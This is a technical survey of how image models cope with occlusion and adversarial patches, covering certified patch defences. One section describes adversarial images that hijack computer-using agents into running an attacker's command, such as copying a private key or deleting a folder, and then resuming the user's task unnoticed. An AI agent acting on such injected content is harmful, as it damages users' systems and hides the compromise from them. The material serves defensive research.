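The network's design also affects how well it recognises partly covered objects. For most of the 2010s, image classifiers were convolutional networks, such as ResNet50. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, using the same weights everywhere. If a black square covers part of the picture, the filter includes the square's pixels in the sum like any others. The next layer combines neighbouring sums, so the square's effect spreads.

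A vision transformer cuts the picture into pieces, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The network computes these weights, known as attention, from the tokens, so it can give a blank piece almost no weight and draw on visible pieces on the other side of the picture.

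*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested image models on ImageNet photographs with some squares blacked out. The squares were chosen at random, starting with the main object, or starting with the background. With half the squares removed at random, ResNet50 got 0.1% right, which is chance for 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, got 70%. A larger version got 37% with 90% of the picture missing. The transformers also did better than ResNet50 when the missing squares came from the object or the background.

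Naseer and colleagues then compared each network's internal summary of a picture before and after removing half its squares. The correlation between the two summaries was 0.13 for ResNet50 and 0.77 for the larger DeiT. Maps of attention weights showed that early layers used the whole picture, while later ones focused on the visible squares.

The test suits transformers unusually well because the black squares line up exactly with the pieces, or tokens, into which the network divides an image, so every token is either untouched or completely blank. If snow flecks cover 20% of the pixels at random, practically every 16 by 16 pixel token contains some, leaving no clean tokens for attention to favour. A solid block of the same total size leaves nearly 80% of the tokens clean. This may be why scattered cover still hurts transformers, although it hurts convolutional networks more. Van Woerden and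 colleagues compared a convolutional and a transformer version of CLIP, both with a clean accuracy of 34.8%. Under snow, the convolutional version had an NAUC of 38.2% and the transformer 60.0%. Under the advancing block, they were nearly level, at 72.2% and 74.8%.

*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) applied the same square-dropping test to models that answer in text and found them robust too. Most of these models use a transformer to process the image.

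Size and training data also help. Among the newer CLIP models in the vehicle study, one family's average NAUC rose from 56.0% at 90 million parameters to 76.6% at 1.88 billion. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, including one that covers the object with geometric shapes and one that covers it with stickers cut from other pictures. They designed the distortions to be rare even in very large collections of web images, so that models could not have learned them in training. On the benchmark as a whole, the best models matched or beat the best people, whereas earlier comparisons had usually favoured people.

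### What the cover looks like

Objects in real scenes are rarely covered by plain grey shapes. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) covers parts of photographs of 196 car models with irregular shapes, and fills the shapes with grey or with cut-outs of real foliage, smoke or rubble. The same pixels of the car are hidden whatever the filling. A transformer trained on clean pictures lost far more accuracy to foliage and rubble than to grey, with smoke in between. Its attention stayed on the visible parts of the car when the cover was grey, but foliage and rubble often drew it onto the cover. Covers therefore reduce accuracy both by hiding evidence and by adding distracting detail.

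OASIC deals separately with the appearance of whatever covers the object and with how much is hidden. It compares each small piece of the picture with pieces from clean reference photographs, one per car model, and scores every pixel for how unusual it looks. It then turns pixels plain grey if they score above a threshold that it sets for each picture, and uses the average score to estimate how much of the picture is hidden. OASIC has several classifiers, each trained with grey covers up to a different maximum size, and it gives the greyed picture to the one whose maximum is closest to the estimate. Gijzen and colleagues had found that each classifier did best near its own maximum and that none was best for every amount of cover.

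The combination raised the area under the accuracy curve by 23.7 points compared with a model trained on clean pictures, and by 18.5 points compared with one trained directly on pictures of objects covered by vegetation. It needs only clean pictures of the objects, without an advance description of what will cover them.

OASIC is much worse at finding the covered parts of a picture when more of it is covered. With 20% of the picture under rubble, it gave a randomly chosen covered pixel a higher score than a randomly chosen visible one 94.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 80% under rubble, the figure was 58.4%, so it can no longer reliably tell car from rubble. It still had the best accuracy at every level of cover in the classification test.

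The colour of the covering also affects recognition. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered parts of 80 photographs with stripes that were black, a colour taken from the object, or a colour taken from the scene behind it. They briefly showed 165 people a striped picture and then a clear one, and asked whether both showed the same kind of object. People got 93.0% right without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. All three drops from the unstriped pictures were statistically significant. Among the stripe colours, only the small difference between black and scene colours was significant.

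Two of the three transformers also did slightly worse with scene colours. The older convolutional networks did clearly worst with black, which testers often use as a neutral blank. A test that used only black covers would therefore underestimate how well these networks handle covers that match the scene.

Training on partly covered pictures helps, but mainly with covers like those used in training. King and colleagues trained a small ResNet on 64 by 64 pixel pictures and tested it on pictures partly covered by squares in colours taken from each picture. It got 61.6% right after training on uncovered pictures, 62.3% after training with a random black square in each picture, and 65.7% after training with coloured squares. Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar dependence on colour with tinted masks. *MixPro* (2023), a training method that combines parts of different pictures, improved the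 transformer DeiT-S at every level of missing squares. Lu found that retraining on covered images raised accuracy considerably, but suspects that the retrained models rely on different features than before.

### A blank region is also a signal

Blacking out part of an image does particular harm because a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. A region that a tester regards as missing is still input to the network, as a black shape with sharp edges, and the network may have learned to associate such shapes with particular objects. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting error missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

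Researchers blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and counted how often ResNet-50 gave each label. On unaltered pictures, the labels were spread fairly evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half of each picture black, the model favoured a few labels, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Labels changed quickly even when the least important squares were blacked out first, so the loss of useful visual information cannot be the main cause. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones.

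This undermines a common way of finding out what a model relies on, which is to hide each part of the picture and see whether the answer changes. Jain and colleagues ran LIME, a popular tool of this kind, with eight different cover colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME marked as important agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

A transformer can avoid this bias. It works on a set of tokens, each labelled with its position, so a tester can delete the tokens for a hidden region instead of painting it black. When this was done, the predicted classes stayed evenly spread, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining ResNet-50 with half the squares blacked out also removed much of the bias. However, deleting tokens requires knowing which region to delete. A tester knows this, and so does a defender who blanks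 out a suspicious region, but a camera with mud on its lens provides no record of which parts of the image are covered.

Later work found that the bias can persist in transformers when the blank squares stay in the image. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant squares changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. This kind of error is particularly dangerous because the model treats missing evidence as a sign of health.

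Their remedy adjusts only the network's output. If z is the list of the network's scores for the m classes, the correction replaces it with Wz + b, where W is an m by m table of numbers and b is a list of m numbers. They fit W and b so that the corrected output for a masked picture matches the network's own label for the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, so any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is the best possible. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking work better than a single one. In tests on medical images, text and tables of patient data, this correction often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the whole network.

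Sridhar and colleagues, like Jain and colleagues before them, measure bias by comparing how often each label appears on masked and clean pictures. A program that ignored the scans and assigned "tumor" and "healthy" at random, in the usual proportions, would show no bias by this measure, so accuracy has to be checked separately. Sridhar and colleagues did so and found that it did not suffer. When the mask hides the tumour, the correction can at best restore the usual odds of each label, and the correct answer would be that the scan no longer shows enough to tell.

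### Random removal and chosen removal

An accuracy curve averages over many random covers, so it gives little information about the worst one. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, measured the difference between the average and worst cases for networks that recognise objects from points in space, such as those a self-driving car's laser scanner records. They only deleted points.

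PointNet, one of the networks Wicker and Kwiatkowska studied, takes a list of points, often 2,048. It computes 1,024 features for each point, then keeps only the highest value of each feature across all points. A point that supplies none of these values does not affect the answer. Typically only 450 to 500 of the 2,048 points matter, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska call these the critical set. If a random deletion removes one of them, a neighbouring point with nearly the same value often takes its place.

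Their search goes through the critical points and deletes each one unless deleting it would raise the network's confidence in the right label. It recalculates the critical set as it goes, and once the predicted label changes, it restores every point it did not need to delete. The table compares this search with random deletion on computer models of everyday objects (ModelNet40) and laser scans from a car (KITTI). VoxNet, the other network, divides space into small cells instead of using a list of points.

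| Network and data | All points | 25% removed, random | 25% removed, chosen | 50% removed, random | 50% removed, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.5% | 79.4% | 17.9% | 78.2% | 4.1% |
| VoxNet, ModelNet40 | 76.1% | 60.9% | 0% | 39.1% | 0% |
| PointNet, KITTI | 73.0% | 72.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 37.5% |
| VoxNet, KITTI | 71.5% | 55.5% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |

PointNet lost only 1 to 4 percentage points of accuracy when half of its input points were deleted at random. When a search chose which half to delete, its accuracy on the everyday objects fell to 4.1%. VoxNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to zero after it lost only 6.5% of its input. In one example, PointNet labelled a person in a winter coat as a plant after the search had removed 32 of 2,048 points.

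These deletions are scattered, and a branch or a sticker could not hide only 32 separate points on a coat. The results therefore show how badly random deletion can underestimate the worst case, but they don't predict the effect of a single solid cover. Image classifiers have a similar weakness with photographs. Lu searched for the most damaging pixels to hide and could fool classifiers by covering fewer than 10% of an image's pixels. An attacker who can also choose what the cover shows has more options.

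### What the scores leave out

Most of these benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong without checking whether the visible part was enough to justify one. Li and colleagues required people to click one of 16 icons even at the strongest distortions, which were meant to reduce either people or a standard transformer to chance. Van Woerden and colleagues describe an NAUC of 100% as perfect robustness, but a model could reach it only by naming vehicles as accurately in an entirely grey picture as in a clean one. OASIC estimates how much of the picture is hidden, which could be a reason to decline to answer, but it uses the estimate only to choose which classifier will answer.

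Tests that require an answer for every picture also reward guessing from context. A model that labels every picture containing water "boat" will score above chance on pictures where the boat itself is hidden, and its score will wrongly suggest that it recognised the boats. Comparing models with people does not solve this problem when the people had to guess as well.

An ordinary benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 signs, it would therefore rank the model that misread 90 above the one that misread only 16 but refused 200.

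## What can an attacker achieve by controlling one region of an image?

An adversarial patch, unlike mud or grey tape, is designed to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer, and it can do so without hiding anything important. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, the classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

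### How a patch is made

An attacker pastes a pattern into a photograph and uses gradients to adjust its colours until the classifier outputs the wrong label. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) found that when a pattern was tuned to one photograph, moving it by a single pixel brought back the original label.

To make a patch that works more widely, the designer uses a different photograph at each step and pastes the pattern in at a random position, size and angle. Brown and colleagues write the aim as

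max over p of E [ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here p is the patch, and A(p, x, l, t) is photograph x with the patch changed by t, such as a rotation, and pasted at position l. E is the average over many photographs, positions and changes. When a patch will be printed, designers also vary the lighting and use only colours that a printer can reproduce.

Because the average covers many scenes, the patch has to outweigh whatever else is in the picture. Brown and colleagues think it succeeds because it is more salient than any real object. A classifier gives one label per picture, so it learns to detect the most prominent item. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the patch.

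Karmon and colleagues doubt this explanation. They took attacked pictures and calculated which pixels would have to change to restore the right label. If the network were responding only to the patch, most of the changes should fall inside it. Many fell elsewhere, and in some pictures few fell inside the patch, so it is not fully clear how patches cause the wrong label.

### Why a patch does more than a plain cover

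Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from ten regions of a speed-limit sign, each contributing one point in favour of 70 over 30. Grey tape over one region removes its point and leaves nine. A patch replaces that point with any value the network can produce for the region. If this can be as low as −12, the total becomes 9 − 12 = −3 and the classifier answers 30. The patch can do more damage because the tape only removes what the region contributed, while the patch's effect is limited only by the most extreme response the network can give.

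LaVAN comes close to isolating the effect of false evidence because its patches sat in a corner, away from the main object. Each patch covered 42 by 42 pixels of a 299 by 299 picture, about 2%. Karmon and colleagues made 14 patches, each for a different wrong label, and tested them on 100 new photographs. The network, Inception v3, gave the attacker's label 74.1% of the time and changed its original label 78.9% of the time. It was at least 90% confident in the attacker's label in only 28.3% of cases. The test was digital, and the attacker had full access to the network.

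Karmon and colleagues report that Brown's patches had to cover about 10% of the picture to work in about 90% of cases, or 35% when disguised. Brown's patches also had to survive rotation and resizing, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) describes a general pattern in which a patch tends to be weaker the more its designer restricts how it looks.

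### Road signs in the laboratory and on real cars

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45". The attack succeeded at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone camera in a moving car.

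The attack was easier because the attackers had trained the classifier themselves and cropped each frame to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the share of pictures read as "45" fell to about 70%, although the classifier still misread 90% of the pictures in total.

A car has to find a sign before it can read it, so it needs a detector, a program that locates and labels every object in a scene. Because a detector considers many regions separately, a patch can't fool it just by being the most prominent thing in the picture. Sharma and colleagues note that patches made for classifiers usually fail on detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was an early reply to the stop-sign attack. Eykholt's group later extended its method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered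 signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They rented or borrowed four recent car models from popular brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They reproduced three published attacks, including Eykholt's, and designed the stickers using two public detectors, since carmakers keep their own detectors secret. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, with three drives for each.

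Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on models that the attacker had not used to design the stickers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. Once three of the four cars had detected a sign, they kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the sign was visible for only one second and then disappeared for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must therefore fool its detector every time it runs. If the detector runs ten times and the stickers work 90% of the time, independently on each run, the sign stays hidden throughout with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign needs to succeed only once, so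 a 10% chance per run gives a 65% chance of success over ten runs.

However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Many of the stickers, which were designed against public detectors, probably did not work on the cars' own models. The tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. None used stickers designed with access to a car's own software, so the results are little evidence of what an attacker with that access could achieve.

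### Robots that follow instructions

Newer targets include the models that now control many robot arms, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a 25 cm square patch using one of these models, FastWAM, and tested it on FastWAM and four others in a simulator. The patch lay on the table under an object the robot had to handle, so it didn't hide the object. The results table shows how often the robots completed their tasks, with 400 trials per figure.

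| Controller | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random pattern shows how much harm an unfamiliar square does when its content is not optimised. That harm was considerable for FastWAM, but for the other four controllers most of the damage came from the optimised content. Position also mattered, as the same patch left success rates between 50.5% and 91% at three other places on the table.

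Attackers could also choose which part of a task to disrupt. In tasks with two objects, the patch lay under the second object, and the robots failed in 293 of 300 trials. In 90% of those failures, the robots had already handled the first object correctly.

Printed copies of the patch also disrupted a real robot. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) gives more useful figures from a physical test. Placing a printed 18 cm square in view of the camera of a real arm running the controller OpenVLA-7B cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials for each figure. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch made a real arm carry out the attacker's chosen movement and then stay still. The arm resumed its task when the patch was removed and stopped again when it was put back.

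Patch attacks can also target vision-language models that drive cars. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several of these models in a driving simulator, using an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

### Agents that use a computer

A computer-using agent uses screenshots to decide what to click or type. An attacker may control part of the screen, for instance by posting an image on social media. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered an image covering about a seventh of the screen so that an agent built on the open model Llama 3.2 would output a harmful program. They tested the image on screens and user requests they had not used to design it. The agent produced exactly that program every time when it always chose its most likely output, and 75% to 90% of the time when it sampled its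 output at random in the usual way. The image failed on a version of the model they had not used to design it.

These experiments measured only the model's output. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also measured the effect on the computer, in 600 cases with five open models. An agent carrying out a harmless task visited a web page that contained the patch. The model wrote out the attacker's command in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the agent changed the computer in 20.3%, for example by copying a private key or deleting a folder.

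UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the command every time but never carried it out successfully, while Qwen3.5-4B changed the computer in 55.8% of cases. In some successful attacks, the agent then returned to the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

The 20.3% figure warrants caution. Every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, where the attacker's command had to go, and the attackers designed each patch on the model they were attacking. Position also mattered. In a control test, the patch produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its intended place on the page and in none of 96 attempts at eight other places. An attacker can control position much better on a web page than on a street, though.

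Both tests were digital and used models with publicly available weights. The robot patch worked on unfamiliar controllers, but Aichberger's image failed on an unfamiliar model. The difference is probably because almost any wrong movement makes a robot fail its task, whereas a hijacked agent has to produce a particular command exactly.

These screen attacks involve both kinds of robustness that earlier sections compared. They change only one region, and they limit how far each pixel in it may move (up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels in AgentHijack) so that the region still looks like an ordinary image. A guarantee against noise of 8/255 would not cover changes that large. A guarantee against any content in the region would, but it would have to hold for a seventh of the screen, which is far larger than the 2% square in most patch research.

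### Why defences that clean the image failed

One early response to patches was to clean the image before classifying it. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) dims areas with sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which patches usually contain. Digital Watermarking (DW) blanks out a dense cluster of pixels that has an unusually strong influence on the network's error. Both methods did well in tests by their designers.

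In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) first attacked each defence with a patch designed for the classifier alone, and roughly reproduced the published results. They then used an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, by optimising the patch against the cleaning step and the classifier together. The table gives accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures.

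| Defence | Patch size | Attack that ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% |
| LGS | 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% |
| DW | 42 by 42 | 56% | 13% |
| DW | 60 by 60 | 45% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners, so even these low scores may flatter the defences.

A test covers only the attacks someone has tried, whereas a certificate guarantees that no attack in the threat model will succeed. Chiang and colleagues therefore built the first certified defence against patches.

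Five years later, uncertified defences were still failing in the same way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers to hide the wearer from a person detector, Faster R-CNN. They optimised the pattern against the undefended detector and two defended versions at once. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96% of frames. With nine different defences, including LGS, the detector missed them in 65% to 98% of frames, although the pattern had been optimised against only two of the nine.

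One of the nine defenses was adversarial training on noise of up to 4/255, and its results help show whether robustness to small changes carries over to patches. The training gave good protection only when the attacker did not account for it. Clothes designed for the undefended detector hid the wearer from the noise-trained one in only 5.5% of frames, but clothes designed for the noise-trained detector did so in 76.6%.

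Such clothes need not look strange. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds its pattern from small tiles that resemble ordinary camouflage, and reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several person detectors. The researchers also made and wore the clothes.

### How realistic is one small square?

Most certificates in the following sections assume a single patch, usually square, with a known maximum size. This assumption makes the proofs manageable, but attackers don't have to follow it.

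The size of the attacked region is probably the most serious problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that limits how strongly any region can activate the network. It clearly helped against patches of the usual size, even when the attacker knew about it. But when they made the patches 1.5 times as wide, the defended detector did no better against adaptive patches than the undefended one did against ordinary patches. Adversarial clothes are larger still, covering most of the body.

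How large a physical patch will appear is also hard to predict. If a program crops the picture tightly to a stop sign 76 cm high, a sticker about 11 cm wide covers 2% of the picture. If the picture shows the whole road instead, the sticker's share of it quadruples each time the car halves its distance to the sign.

A patch's shape matters less, as long as the patch fits inside the square that the guarantee assumes. Stickers spread across a sign, as in Eykholt's attack, may need a much larger square to contain them. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a pattern of dots placed on the camera, which affects scattered parts of every picture.

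In other respects, the standard model overstates what an attacker can do. It assumes that the attacker knows the system completely and controls every pixel in the patch exactly, but a printed patch has to work despite glare, blur and odd angles. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) cites clutter, motion blur and distorted perspective as reasons why physical attacks on unfamiliar robots are harder than simulated ones. A defence with no certificate may therefore stop many real attackers, as most of the commercial cars did. A certified defence may still fail if the attacker uses a larger patch than the certificate covers.

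## How can a model be proved to keep the right answer under a patch?

Nobody can test every pattern that fits into a 32 by 32 square, so a proof has to cover them all at once. The most ambitious guarantee is certified recovery, which means the defended model still returns the right label whatever the patch shows and wherever the attacker puts it. Researchers check each picture in a labelled test set for this guarantee and report the share that pass, called certified accuracy.

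### Tracking the patch through the network

Chiang's group built the first certified defence by calculating how far a patch could push every number inside the network. If the patch's position is known, each colour value under it can be anything from 0 to 1, and all the others stay fixed. Suppose the inputs to a unit have midpoints c and half-widths h. With weights w and constant d, its output must lie between

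w·c + d − |w|·h and w·c + d + |w|·h.

The defender applies the ReLU to both ends of this range and moves on to the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label ends up above the highest possible score for every other label, no pattern at that position can change the answer. The defender repeats the calculation for every other position. A 5 by 5 patch has 28 × 28 = 784 positions in a 32 by 32 picture.

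These ranges are valid but often much too wide. For example, a unit that subtracts a value from itself always outputs 0, but if the value reaches it by two routes, each with a range from 0 to 1, the method gives a range from −1 to 1. The extra width builds up over the layers, so the network needs special training to keep its ranges narrow. To save time, Chiang and colleagues calculated ranges for only a few patch positions per training picture, chosen at random or by a second network that predicted the most dangerous ones. They still checked every position when they issued certificates.

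On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the method still classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly and certified 30.8%. It was too slow to run on ImageNet.

### Voting over small views

A patch can affect only the views of a picture that contain part of it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used this by giving the classifier one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time. A picture 224 pixels wide has 224 such bands, one starting at each column, if bands that run past the right edge continue from the left. The classifier labels each band separately, and the most common label becomes the answer.

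If the bands are b pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most m + b − 1 bands. With b = 19 and m = 32, that is 50 bands, so an attacker controls at most 50 votes. Moving all 50 from the leading label to the runner-up narrows the gap by 100, so the answer is safe if the lead exceeds 100 votes. Suppose 150 bands of a sign vote for the label "70" and 40 vote for "30". The worst possible patch leaves "70" ahead by 100 votes to 90. If the votes were 140 and 45, the attacker could turn them into 90 and 95, which would change the answer to "30".

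Randomized smoothing adds noise to many copies of a picture and has to estimate the majority vote from that sample. Here the defender can classify all 224 bands and count the votes exactly, hence "(de)randomized" in the title.

A band of 19 columns contains only 8.5% of the picture, which limits how reliable each vote can be. Wider bands would help, but a patch would then overlap more of them. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 56.2% of pictures against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, far more than interval bounds did. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, it classified only 44.4% of clean pictures correctly and certified 14.0%, taking 4.7 seconds per picture.

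PatchGuard, a defence from 2021, gets its small views from a single run of the network. It uses a convolutional network, such as the ResNet variant BagNet, whose internal features each depend on only a small window of the picture, called a receptive field. If the windows are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide touches at most (p + r − 1)/s of them in each direction, rounded up. With windows 17 pixels wide and 8 apart, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 windows in a 224-pixel picture.

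The defence must also limit how much those 36 features can affect the answer. In the earlier example of a sign with ten regions, a patch could replace one region's point with −12 and reverse the total. If the defender limits every region's contribution to between −1 and +1, the worst total is 9 − 1 = 8, and the answer stays the same. A defence called Clipped BagNet applies such a limit, while BagCert takes a majority vote over the windows. On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of pictures at 44 milliseconds per picture, and BagCert certified 22.7% at about 14 milliseconds. Both gave the right answer on only about half of the clean pictures, because each feature could draw on only a small window.

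Transformers made voting over bands more accurate, because they can drop the tokens for the hidden part of the picture. Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP, three defences from around 2022, all do this. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison for PatchCURE, the most robust versions of these defences certified 38% to 42% of ImageNet pictures and classified 73% to 79% of clean ones correctly. They needed more than ten times as much computation as an undefended transformer.

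The same idea works for text. RobustRAG, a defence for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. A planted document can corrupt only the answer drawn from it, so it cannot change the combined answer if the other answers favour one result by a large enough margin.

### Masking twice

PatchCleanser takes the opposite approach and blanks out only a small part of the picture at a time, so the classifier can still use most of it. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they prepare a grid of overlapping masks, at least one of which will completely cover the patch wherever it is. For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per side, the patch has 193 possible starting positions along each side. 193/6 rounds up to 33, so the masks start 33 pixels apart, and each must be 32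 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide to leave no gaps. This gives 36 masks, each covering 8.2% of the picture.

The defence labels a picture as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked copies.
2. If all 36 labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each copy whose label differs from it, and apply every mask in the grid to that copy as a second mask. If none of the second masks changes the copy's label, return that label.
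4. If no copy passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

The proof requires the base classifier to give the right label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. The defender can check this condition on a clean, labelled picture. If it holds and an attacker then adds a patch, some mask M covers the patch completely. The attacked picture with M in place is identical to the clean picture with M in place, because M blanks every pixel that the attacker changed.

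Step 2 cannot return a wrong label, because the copy under M has the right one and a unanimous vote must agree with it. Step 3 cannot return a wrong label either. The second masks include M, and adding M to a copy with a wrong label removes the patch. This leaves the clean picture under two masks, which gets the right label, so the copy fails the test. Step 4 returns the most common label. If that label were wrong, the copy under M would differ from it and go through step 3. The patch is already gone from that copy, so every second mask would leave the right label, and step 3 would have returned it. The defence therefore always returns the right label.

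The argument holds regardless of how the classifier works or what the patch shows. The first round always produces at least one trustworthy copy, but the defender needs the second round to tell which copy that is.

If the first-round predictions all match, as they usually do on clean pictures, an answer takes 36 runs of the classifier. A certificate requires checking 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks plus 36 single masks, or 666 runs. An answer also takes at most 666 runs if the program reuses its results. The grid keeps the number of runs manageable, since masks at all 37,249 possible patch positions would form nearly 700 million pairs.

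With a vision transformer as the base classifier, PatchCleanser got 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures right, compared with 84.8% without the defence, and certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. An average answer took 672 milliseconds, compared with 17 for the classifier alone. Using only four masks cut this to 79 milliseconds, but each mask had to be 128 pixels wide and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster second round that compares masked copies with different labels in pairs. For each pair, the program applies both masks at once and eliminates any copy whose label differs from the result. The same certificate holds because the copy whose mask covers the patch is never eliminated, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

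Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and real attacks may not reduce accuracy that far. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a fairly weak attack left PatchCleanser 77.2% accurate, and a stronger one with ten tries at placing the patch left it 69.9% accurate, compared with a certified accuracy of 63.6%. Both attacks targeted the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might reduce accuracy further, but no attack within the threat model can reduce it below 63.6%.

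*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-round method to pictures with several labels, and describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for pictures with one.

### Trading guarantees for speed

PatchCURE combines small receptive fields with double masking by splitting a transformer at a chosen layer. The layers before the split run once, with each token's attention restricted to a small group of neighbours so that a patch can corrupt only the groups it touches. PatchCURE then applies the two rounds of masks to the resulting features instead of the picture, so only the layers after the split have to run for every mask.

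A later split leaves less computation to repeat. With all 12 attention layers before the split, PatchCURE processed 190 pictures per second, about as many as an undefended transformer. It classified 78.3% of clean pictures correctly and certified 44.2%. With nine layers before the split, it processed 58 pictures per second and certified 46.7%. The most robust version splits before the first layer and masks the picture itself, much as PatchCleanser does. It certified 61.6% but processed only two pictures per second.

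Most of the lost robustness comes from the size of the groups. The fast version groups tokens into seven strips, each 224 by 32 pixels. A 32-pixel patch covers only 2% of the picture, but it can overlap two strips and corrupt two-sevenths of the features, all of which a mask then has to remove. Smaller groups of 32 by 32 pixels limit the corruption to about 8% of the features, but in a fast version they reduced clean accuracy to 71.3%, because the early layers could no longer relate distant parts of the picture.

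Even so, the fast PatchCURE certified more pictures than any of the voting defences, most of which were much slower. A defender with a strict time limit, such as the maker of a car's camera system, has good reason to prefer it to PatchCleanser.

### Why one round of masks is not enough

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, try to recover the label with a single round. They place the masks so densely that at least k of them completely cover every possible patch. A mask M pixels wide covers a patch p pixels wide if the patch's centre lies in a stretch of length M − p in the middle of the mask. Laying these stretches end to end covers every position once, and packing them u times as densely along one side and v times along the other covers each position k = u × v times. For square pictures of side L, the number of masks is

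N = ⌈uL/(M − p)⌉ × ⌈vL/(M − p)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues use 48-pixel masks and k = 3 × 2. The formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and each requires a run of the classifier. They present the method as more efficient because its cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square. But 1,176 runs is more than PatchCleanser's worst case of 666, and far more than the 36 it needs when the first round agrees.

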